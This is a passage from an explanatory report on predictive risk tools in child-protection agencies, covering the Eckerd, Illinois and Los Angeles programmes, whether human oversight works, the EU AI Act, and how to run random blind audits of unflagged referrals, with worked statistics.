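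A quality specialist independently read each case file and answered nine questions. These included whether the safety plan was good enough for the risk of leaving the child at home, whether the case manager knew of any new dangers, whether visits were frequent enough to reveal them, and whether anyone had acted on the supervisor's recommendations. All nine concerned the agency's own work, so a bad answer led to a task for the agency rather than a rating of the parents.

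If the specialist couldn't answer "yes" to every question, she met the worker and supervisor, usually the same day. They agreed on specific actions, such as an immediate home visit, and she ticked these off as staff completed them. If an action was late, she reminded the case manager and then went to more senior managers. The reviews continued until the risk factors had gone, the case had closed or the child had turned three.

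Reviews like these take a lot of staff time. According to Eckerd Connects' *Annual Quality Assurance Report FY 2019-2020*, a team of four specialists and a supervisor completed 591 of them in Hillsborough that year, or about three a week for each specialist, on top of other audits. Eckerd reported that, seven years into the programme, staff still weren't monitoring safety plans regularly and high turnover was weakening the effect of the coaching.

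Lindert told Congress that no child in the population Eckerd served had died from maltreatment in the three years after the programme began. A commission in Los Angeles called this a "100 percent reduction". But Eckerd got the contract because the previous years had been exceptionally bad, and such years often give way to better ones. If $\lambda$ is the usual number of deaths per year and deaths occur independently, the chance of three years without one is

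$$e^{-3\lambda}$$

The chance of this is about 1 in 8,000 if the county normally had three deaths a year, but 22 percent if it normally had one every two years. The fall is therefore impressive only if the earlier death rate was typical of the county. Eckerd had also replaced the previous agency and checked every open case, so the programme may not account for all of the fall.

A later study, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), evaluated a statewide version that reviewed investigations while they were still open. It compared high-risk children whose investigators received the reviews and coaching with others who got the usual service. The programme did not reduce severe maltreatment over the following 12 months, and the odds were slightly higher in the reviewed group (odds ratio 1.05). The study wasn't randomized, so the two groups may have differed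 in other ways. The paper suggests that 12 months may be too long for a better investigation to make a measurable difference. That is plausible, but agencies adopt the programme to prevent serious harm, so they shouldn't dismiss the result for that reason.

### Why Illinois ended its version

The Illinois tool, a version of Rapid Safety Feedback, gave more than 4,100 children a supposed 90 percent or greater chance of death or serious injury. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the *Chicago Tribune*'s finding that 369 children, all under nine, had a score of 100 percent. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

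If these scores had been true probabilities, at least about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. Eckerd Connects, as the organization was by then called, replied that a score measured how closely a child matched past cases of death and severe maltreatment, and admitted that the wording on the state's screen had been confusing.

When serious harm is rare, a child can match the pattern of earlier victims and still be very unlikely to come to harm. Suppose that 150 of 150,000 children come to serious harm, and that the pattern fits 90 percent of them and 3 percent of the other children. About 4,630 children then match the pattern, and 135 of them, or 2.9 percent, come to harm. A screen that showed "90 percent" as a matching child's chance of harm would overstate it about thirtyfold.

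Eckerd also pointed out that the 4,100 cases were less than 3 percent of those it had analysed over two years. The 4,100 come to about 2,050 a year, and 14 specialists working at the Hillsborough team's pace could have reviewed each case once. Eckerd says it recommended that experienced, specially trained staff use the scores, not front-line caseworkers. Illinois seems to have given the scores to caseworkers anyway, without enough of the review that was meant to make them useful.

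The system also failed to flag some children who later died. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* names two, Itachi Boyle and Semaj Crosby, both under two years old. Semaj died after at least ten abuse investigations. The *Tribune* found data-entry errors in both cases, and Associated Press (2017) reports that the program often failed to link a child's investigations to those of siblings or of other adults in the home. A reviewer who asked "Who else lives here, and what do we know about them?" might have found connections that the software missed.

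Beverly Walker, who ran the Illinois agency, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017, saying it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Two missed deaths can't show how accurate a system is, because any list of less than 3 percent of cases will leave out some tragedies. Eckerd blamed the state's faulty data. That may explain the misses, but it doesn't help an agency that has no better data. Shapiro and Snyder (2025) write in their business-school case, *Predicting Harm, Managing Risk*, that the system tied up limited resources and sometimes obscured what staff could see.

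### Flags for supervisors in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles County, a 2019 audit found that supervisors often finished their reviews long after social workers had made decisions about a child's safety (quoted in GCN, 2022). In August 2021, the county began using its foster-care model in three offices to show supervisors which new investigations needed closer supervision. The model marked investigations that scored in the top 10 percent and involved a child aged ten or younger. Supervisors also got a report summarizing the family's history.

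The county first called these investigations "complex risk". Members of an advisory group thought the label reflected badly on families, so the county changed it to "enhanced support", which describes what the agency should do. *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (Kalisher and Abendroth, 2022) found that the system marked 151 investigations, or 7.7 percent, in the first three months. Supervisors had an average of one or two at a time, a far more manageable number than in Illinois.

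The next steps varied by office. The county had given supervisors strategies to choose from but no fixed procedure. One office wrote a protocol that led to earlier and more frequent consultations, and a supervisor there expected fewer families to return as a result. Elsewhere, some staff noticed no change. Kalisher and Abendroth recommended a clear protocol requiring teamwork and a senior manager's approval.

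The closer supervision also took time from other families. Some social workers said their other referrals "took a back seat", and one doubted that 30 days was long enough to investigate a family with so much history. They suggested more time or a special unit of experienced staff.

In a July 2026 update, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe an evaluation that found a statistically significant 23 percent reduction in the rate of deaths and near-deaths after these investigations, compared with equally high-risk investigations in other offices. Families in the pilot offices also had more contact with staff. Los Angeles County DCFS analysed the pilot up to December 2023 and reported that it did not increase racial disparities.

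However, the people who built the model also wrote the update, and the county did not assign offices at random. The comparison covers only the marked investigations, although social workers had said that other families got less attention. If half of all deaths and near-deaths follow marked investigations, a 23 percent rise among the other families would cancel out the benefit. Nothing suggests such a rise occurred, but the comparison can't rule it out. The county has since extended the system to its other offices, the last of which was due to start in late summer 2026, so it will soon have no offices without the system to compare against.

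Since July 2025, three offices have also used low scores to look for investigations they might close without a visit. To qualify, an investigation must have a score in the bottom half, and the hotline must have allowed five days for a response. Other rules exclude cases such as those involving allegations of sexual abuse or families with an open case. Under the first version of these rules, 378 of 2,005 investigations qualified in five months.

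Staff in all three offices then read the hotline account and drop any referral that clearly needs an investigation. They check the family's history and police records, and in two offices they also call people who know the family, including the person who made the report. Two offices hold a weekly meeting, using a worksheet with headings for worries, strengths and "gray areas". The team can close an investigation only if everyone present agrees and a senior manager approves.

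This reading has proved necessary because all three offices said the system sometimes marked neglect referrals as possible closures even though the hotline account called for an investigation, typically because the family had little history. Daniel's referral could easily be one of them. This error is also more dangerous than an unnecessary supervision meeting, because it can mean nobody visits the child.

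### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Eckerd and the Los Angeles developers both emphasize that people make the decisions, an assurance agencies often give when they introduce such tools. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that this assurance can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them.

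If Green is right, a rule requiring oversight gives the public a false sense of security and makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. It also lets the agency blame the caseworker who had the final say when a decision goes wrong, while the vendor and the managers who bought the tool avoid responsibility. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review and approve both before the agency adopts the tool.

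People do sometimes catch errors, as Allegheny's staff did when they corrected many of the tool's wrong scores. Catching errors also isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several other roles, such as taking responsibility for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. Daniel's mother can explain her shifts to a caseworker and get an answer, which has value even if the decision stays the same. The paper also argues that lawmakers should specify which role the person should perform, since someone who is good at one may be poor at another.

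Whether a person improves a tool's accuracy is a question that an agency can test. Suppose a tool's recommendations are wrong in a share $w$ of cases, and staff override a share $a$ of the wrong ones and a share $b$ of the right ones. Their overrides remove more errors than they add only if

$$w\,a > (1-w)\,b$$

Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. If staff override 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and 5 percent of the right ones, they correct six errors and introduce 4.5. If they override 10 percent of the right ones, they introduce nine, and the agency would make fewer errors if staff always followed the tool. The more accurate the tool, the more selective staff have to be for their overrides to reduce errors. An agency could measure both override rates by giving staff closed cases with known facts and some deliberately wrong recommendations. However, this calculation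 counts all errors equally, and "wrong" needs a definition based on children's safety, not on what the agency later decided.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

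Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since in Skitka's flight experiment, teaching students about automation bias did not reduce their omission errors.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. That should cover many of the European welfare models described earlier. The list also includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does, and tools that help officials examine asylum applications. It has no entry for tools that help decide whether to investigate a family. A tool that allocates family support could count as one that controls access to an essential service, but it is less clear whether a hotline risk score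 would.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 addresses only part of Green's objection. It requires more than the ability to reject a tool's output, and together with Article 26 it covers training and authority. But it doesn't itself require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that its own staff catch the tool's errors under their usual workload.

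### Time, information and protection for dissent

A caseworker has little authority over a decision if she has no time to investigate. An agency that asks for closer work on some families should therefore give their workers fewer other cases or, as the Los Angeles staff suggested, set up a separate unit. It should also give workers credit for checking facts. In the county's Torrance office, a worker who gathers the facts that allow the office to close a low-risk referral gets credit for that part of the investigation. Without such credit, the time she spends on phone calls could look unproductive.

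The caseworker also needs information that doesn't come from the system. She should have the caller's own words and the original records, and be free to phone the school or visit the home. She should also know what the score predicts and which kinds of facts it leaves out. Gizmodo reported that in Illinois, neither parents nor caseworkers could find out exactly which data affected a score or how much weight each item had. A caseworker who doubted a score of 100 therefore couldn't find out whether it depended on a mistake in the data.

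Families can supply some of the missing information if they feel safe doing so. Munro cites a study in which 31 percent of parents said they had felt unable to challenge factual errors made about them at case conferences. Some may have feared that correcting a professional would make them look difficult. Before a conference, someone who doesn't decide the case could go through the facts with the parents and bring their corrections to the meeting.

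Staff who disagree with a score also need protection. The Douglas County team, for example, feared that a supervisor would overrule it. An agency can state in writing that disagreeing with a score is not misconduct, and managers can judge a decision by what the worker knew at the time and whether she checked that information. Eckerd's reviews may also have helped, since Lindert said that case managers had other people "sharing liability" with them. The protection should cover disagreements within the team too. If three members want to close Ruby's referral and one wants a visit, that member should be able to send the file to a second reader before it closes, without asking her supervisor's permission.

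## How can an agency find out what it is missing among unflagged cases?

If a team member has doubts about closing a referral, a second reader can review it. Referrals that nobody doubted stay closed, and the agency can find out how many were closed by mistake only by reviewing some of them.

### Why results from flagged cases can't show narrowed attention

In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, staff found 63 of the harmed children among the unflagged cases, instead of 90, after they stopped reading those files closely. Every statistic about flagged cases would be the same either way, so an agency could not use those statistics to detect that staff had missed 27 more children.

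Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge who detains a defendant, after which nobody can learn whether he would have come back to court. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. If only patients with suspicious results get the definitive test, a hospital can't tell how many of the others are ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites research showing that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can produce badly wrong estimates of its performance.

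An agency that checks its own decisions may still skip the cases it closed. When Action for Child Protection reviewed Florida's child-abuse hotline, it read only reports that the hotline had screened in, and found that the facts supported the screening decision in 93 percent of them. The reviewers ran out of time for the screened-out reports and said that these still needed checking.

*Florida Department of Children and Families Hotline Case Review* (Costello, 2016) describes a random sample of 41 reports that the hotline had screened out in late 2015. The reviewers thought that six of them (15 percent) should have led to an investigation, and they couldn't judge another four because there was too little information. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 28 percent, even before allowing for those four. Costello read 39 of the reports herself,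 knowing that the hotline had screened them all out. An agency could check unflagged referrals in much the same way, although this review didn't concern a risk score.

### How to run a random, blind audit

The agency first needs a complete list of the referrals it closed, which can be hard to compile. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor called the quality of that state's data on screened-out referrals questionable. A sample drawn from the list also can't include calls that hotline workers never recorded.

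The agency then reserves some of its review time for files that a computer picks at random from the list. American unemployment insurance already works this way. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) requires states to draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week. Over a year, the samples must include at least 150 of each of three types of denial. Investigators independent of the original decision check the sampled claims. A denied claim resembles a closed referral because the agency would otherwise have no reason to look at either again. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from a workers' rights group, explains how to use the results to check how often states wrongly deny claims.

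The review should also be blind. Someone removes the score, the flag, the decision and everything that happened later, and mixes flagged and unflagged files. The reviewer gets what the screening team could have known on the day, writes down what she would have decided, and names the facts that matter. Blinding won't be perfect, because a long family history suggests a high score and a note may mention the score.

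The reviewer should also hear the original call if a recording exists. Costello listened to the calls and found that some written reports left out things the caller had said. One caller said that a grandfather in the home had dementia, but the hotline worker didn't write it down, so a reviewer who read only the file would have missed it too.

Reviews of casework could use two distinctions from the unemployment audits. Investigators in those audits note when a claim was rightly denied but for the wrong reason. The equivalent in child protection would be a harmless referral that a team closed only because it was unflagged. Investigators also report separately the wrongful denials that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. For a child-protection agency, these would be referrals closed by mistake and then reopened after another call.

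Reviewers' judgements are opinions rather than observed outcomes, so an agency could report them separately from injuries that hospital records confirm. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes a similar separation for patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of how doctors had treated them. It evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' best guesses, and keeps the results apart from those for patients whose outcomes are known.

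### Turning a sample into an estimate

Suppose an agency closed 5,000 unflagged referrals and 400 flagged ones last year. It rereads 500 of the unflagged files and 100 of the flagged ones. At 45 minutes per file, the review takes 450 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job. The reviewers find a missed concern, meaning a fact that should have led to an investigation, in ten of the unflagged files and eight of the flagged ones.

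An unflagged file had a one in ten chance of selection, so each missed concern found there stands for ten. A flagged file had a one in four chance, so each stands for four. This is called inverse-probability weighting. If $y_i$ is 1 when file $i$ contains a missed concern and 0 when it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the file's chance of selection, the estimated total is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{p_i} = 10 \times 10 + 8 \times 4 = 132$$

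After weighting, unflagged files account for 100 of the 132 missed concerns, although the raw counts of ten and eight make the two groups look about equally important.

Some people can also be more likely to be sampled than others without anyone planning it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* notes that claimants who receive payments for longer are more likely to appear in its samples. Similarly, a family with four closed referrals is about four times as likely to appear in a sample of referrals as a family with one, which matters if the agency wants to count families.

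Ten missed concerns in 500 files is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4 percent. Across all 5,000 unflagged files, that is about 50 to 200 missed concerns.

As with the summaries of barring referrals, finding no problems in a sample doesn't prove that there are none elsewhere. If the reviewers had found no missed concerns in 150 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, or about 100 missed concerns. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the rule of three, which estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases checked. It adds that anyone who reports finding nothing should say how thoroughly they looked.

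A random sample can also show whom the flags miss. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which claims for parental benefit to investigate. In 2017, it investigated 5,082 claims picked by the model and 1,047 picked at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* compared the two groups. The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. It was also more likely to overlook mistakes by men, by people with degrees and by people with above-median incomes. The agency could not have learned this from the model's selections alone. It has since stopped using the model and has no current plans to bring it back, according to Computer Weekly.

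### Combining random checks with targeted ones

Most randomly chosen files contain no missed concern, so managers may prefer to spend review time on cases that look worrying. The IRS, the American tax authority, faces the same conflict. It audits some returns at random to estimate how much tax people don't pay, and others because they look suspicious.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in. The method then groups returns with similar predictions, picks a group at random, with better odds for groups with higher predictions, and picks a return at random from that group. Returns with high predictions are therefore more likely to be audited, but every return has some known chance, so the IRS can weight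 the results as in the example above.

The method was tested on the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, it could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns.

| How the audits were chosen | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
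| Combined method, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Combined method, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

When the audits covered only the taxpayers with the highest predictions, the researchers had to use the model to estimate everyone else's unpaid tax. These estimates varied little between trials, but they were off by 16 percent on average. A child-protection agency that used its risk model to estimate how much danger it was missing could make the same kind of mistake, and the consistency of the estimates would make it hard to notice.

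The more precise version of the combined method recovered 3.2 times as much tax as random audits. But its estimates were spread 1.7 times as widely as those from a purely random sample, so the IRS would need almost three times as many audits to match the random sample's precision.

An agency that borrows this method needs to set a minimum chance of selection. If a low-scoring file with a one in 500 chance is selected and contains a missed concern, it adds 500 to the estimate. With a minimum of one in 20, it would add at most 20. Henderson and colleagues include a similar minimum as an option.

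The risk score may also be a poor guide to missed concerns, because many of them will involve facts that weren't in the model's data. The agency could instead sample more heavily from closed referrals that are about babies or that mention an adult who isn't in the household record.

The IRS has adopted a simpler combination of random and targeted selection. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a pilot that uses AI to choose returns for the IRS's research audits. For tax year 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from groups covering the whole population and chose another 2,500 because the filers seemed likely to owe much more tax. The total of 4,000 is much smaller than the 14,200 returns it sampled for 2015. GAO reports that the sample now includes fewer than 500 returns claiming a tax credit for low earners, down from more than 2,500, so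 the IRS knows less about that group.

Auditors also miss problems. The IRS adjusts its estimate of individuals' underreported tax to include what its examiners fail to detect, and GAO reports that this adjustment nearly doubled the estimate, from $145 billion to $278 billion. In a pilot with very wealthy taxpayers, two groups of examiners reviewed the same returns and generally found different problems.

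A child-protection agency can roughly estimate how many concerns its reviewers overlook by having two of them read the same files separately. Suppose one finds eight missed concerns, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's eight, so she probably found about half of all the missed concerns. That suggests a total of 12, two more than the reviewers found between them. If some concerns are so subtle that both reviewers tend to miss them, the true total is higher.

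### Signs that attention has narrowed

An audit shows how much staff are missing, but not whether the tool is the cause, since they may have missed just as much before they had it. To find out, the agency can run the model for several months before launch without showing anyone the scores. It can then compare how staff handled the referrals that would have had no flag with how they handle unflagged referrals after launch.

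| What to measure | Sign of narrowed attention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed concerns in closed, unflagged referrals | The rate rises after launch | A small rise is hard to detect |
| Time spent and documents opened | Both fall for unflagged referrals | Staff may be working faster without missing more |
| Facts the model lacks, such as a new adult in the home | Staff raise them less often | Notes don't record everything people say |
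| Test files with a known danger and a low score | Staff miss more dangers when they see the score | People may read more carefully if they suspect a test |
| Days without the tool | Staff notice more on these days | Habits from other days may carry over |

The first measure is closest to what the agency cares about, but it needs a lot of files. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of files needed in each period is about

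$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If staff missed a concern in 2 percent of closed referrals before launch and 3 percent afterwards, the rate of missed concerns would have risen by half. The agency would have to review about 3,800 files from each period to have a good chance of detecting that increase. An audit of 500 would probably not detect it.

Test files need far fewer readings because each one contains a danger. The agency could write up a referral like Daniel's, with his nights alone and the boyfriend, and show half the teams a score of 4. If 80 percent of teams would investigate without the score but only 60 percent would with it, about 80 readings of each version would probably be enough to detect the difference. Staff should know that the agency uses test files, and nobody should enter an invented family in the real records.

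Time spent and documents opened are the easiest measures to collect because the system can log them, but they are also easy to misread. If teams spend two minutes less on each unflagged referral and the audit finds no more missed concerns than before, the tool may just have saved them time. If they spend less time and the audit finds more missed concerns, the agency has a much stronger reason to think that teams are skimming.

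### Randomizing who sees the tool

The strongest test is to choose at random the meetings or days when staff have the tool. The larger Colorado trial randomized families instead, which is a good way to find out whether seeing a child's score helps that child. But that design can't detect whether a flagged family takes time from the next family on the agenda, because both are discussed in a meeting where the tool is in use. If some days are without the tool, the agency can compare unflagged referrals on days with it to referrals on the other days that would not have been flagged.

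Randomizing whole offices would avoid switching the tool on and off, but it takes a much larger study, because referrals to the same office have a lot in common. If $m$ referrals share each random assignment and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.02, this is 1.06 for a meeting with four referrals and about 11 for an office with 500.

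Researchers can learn from agencies that already assign cases to staff at random. *Prediction versus discretion* examines caseworkers who decide which jobseekers get help and who may know things the algorithm doesn't. Because jobseekers are assigned to caseworkers at random, the researchers can test whether departures from the algorithm's advice raise or lower employment. A child-protection agency that assigns referrals in rotation could compare how much each worker misses, and whether those who follow the score most closely miss more.

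No local trial can show whether a tool prevents deaths. Suppose serious injury follows one referral in 100 and the tool reduces this by a fifth. By the formula above, a trial would need about 35,000 referrals with the tool and 35,000 without it to detect the reduction. If death follows one referral in 10,000, detecting a reduction of a fifth would require about 3.5 million referrals in each group, more in total than American agencies receive in a year and a half. Agencies therefore have to rely on more common outcomes, such as the hospital visits in the Colorado trial, or pool their results with those of other agencies that use the same tool.

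### What random checks ask of families

Rereading a file barely affects the family, though one more person sees private details. A random home visit would reveal more, because the file can't include a boyfriend whom nobody has reported. But it would send an investigator to a family that nobody has reason to suspect, and it might frighten the children. Even from a call to the school, teachers would learn that the agency is asking about the family. An agency can learn some of what a visit would show by matching closed referrals to later hospital records, with names removed before analysts see the records.

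The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues in *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) that random tax audits turn honest people into "guinea pigs", who spend time and money proving that they did nothing wrong. It wants Congress to compensate them and to consider waiving any tax and penalties that a random audit uncovers, except in cases of fraud. In 1995, a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for such costs, but Congress didn't adopt it, and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits instead. The audits stopped, and for about a decade the IRS couldn't update the formulas it used to choose returns, which probably meant more audits of honest taxpayers.

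Benefits agencies can unintentionally shift the burden of an audit to claimants. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* says unemployment benefits may be interrupted if claimants don't fully respond to a random audit. The audit is meant to check the agency's accuracy, yet a claimant who misses a letter could lose the money she lives on. The agency should search its own records first and keep paying while it waits for an answer.

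An agency should also be careful how it labels the mistakes it finds. In Sweden, caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of a random sample of claims. The Swedish agency counted every claim with two or more such days as fraud, though nobody had investigated whether the parents meant to cheat. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this rule classed nearly a quarter of the mistaken claims as intentional. With a cutoff of four days, the share would have been just over 6 percent.

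Unlike a benefits agency, which can waive an honest mistake it finds by chance, a child-protection agency has to act when it finds a child in danger. A reviewer who finds a serious concern should record it for the audit and then tell a duty supervisor the same day. The supervisor can look up what has happened since and decide whether to reopen the referral, using the same standard as for any other family. The agency also has to draw its sample often enough to find these concerns while it can still help. The unemployment programme gives investigators 90 days to finish most of their checks, which would be far too long for a seven-year-old who is alone at night with his sister.
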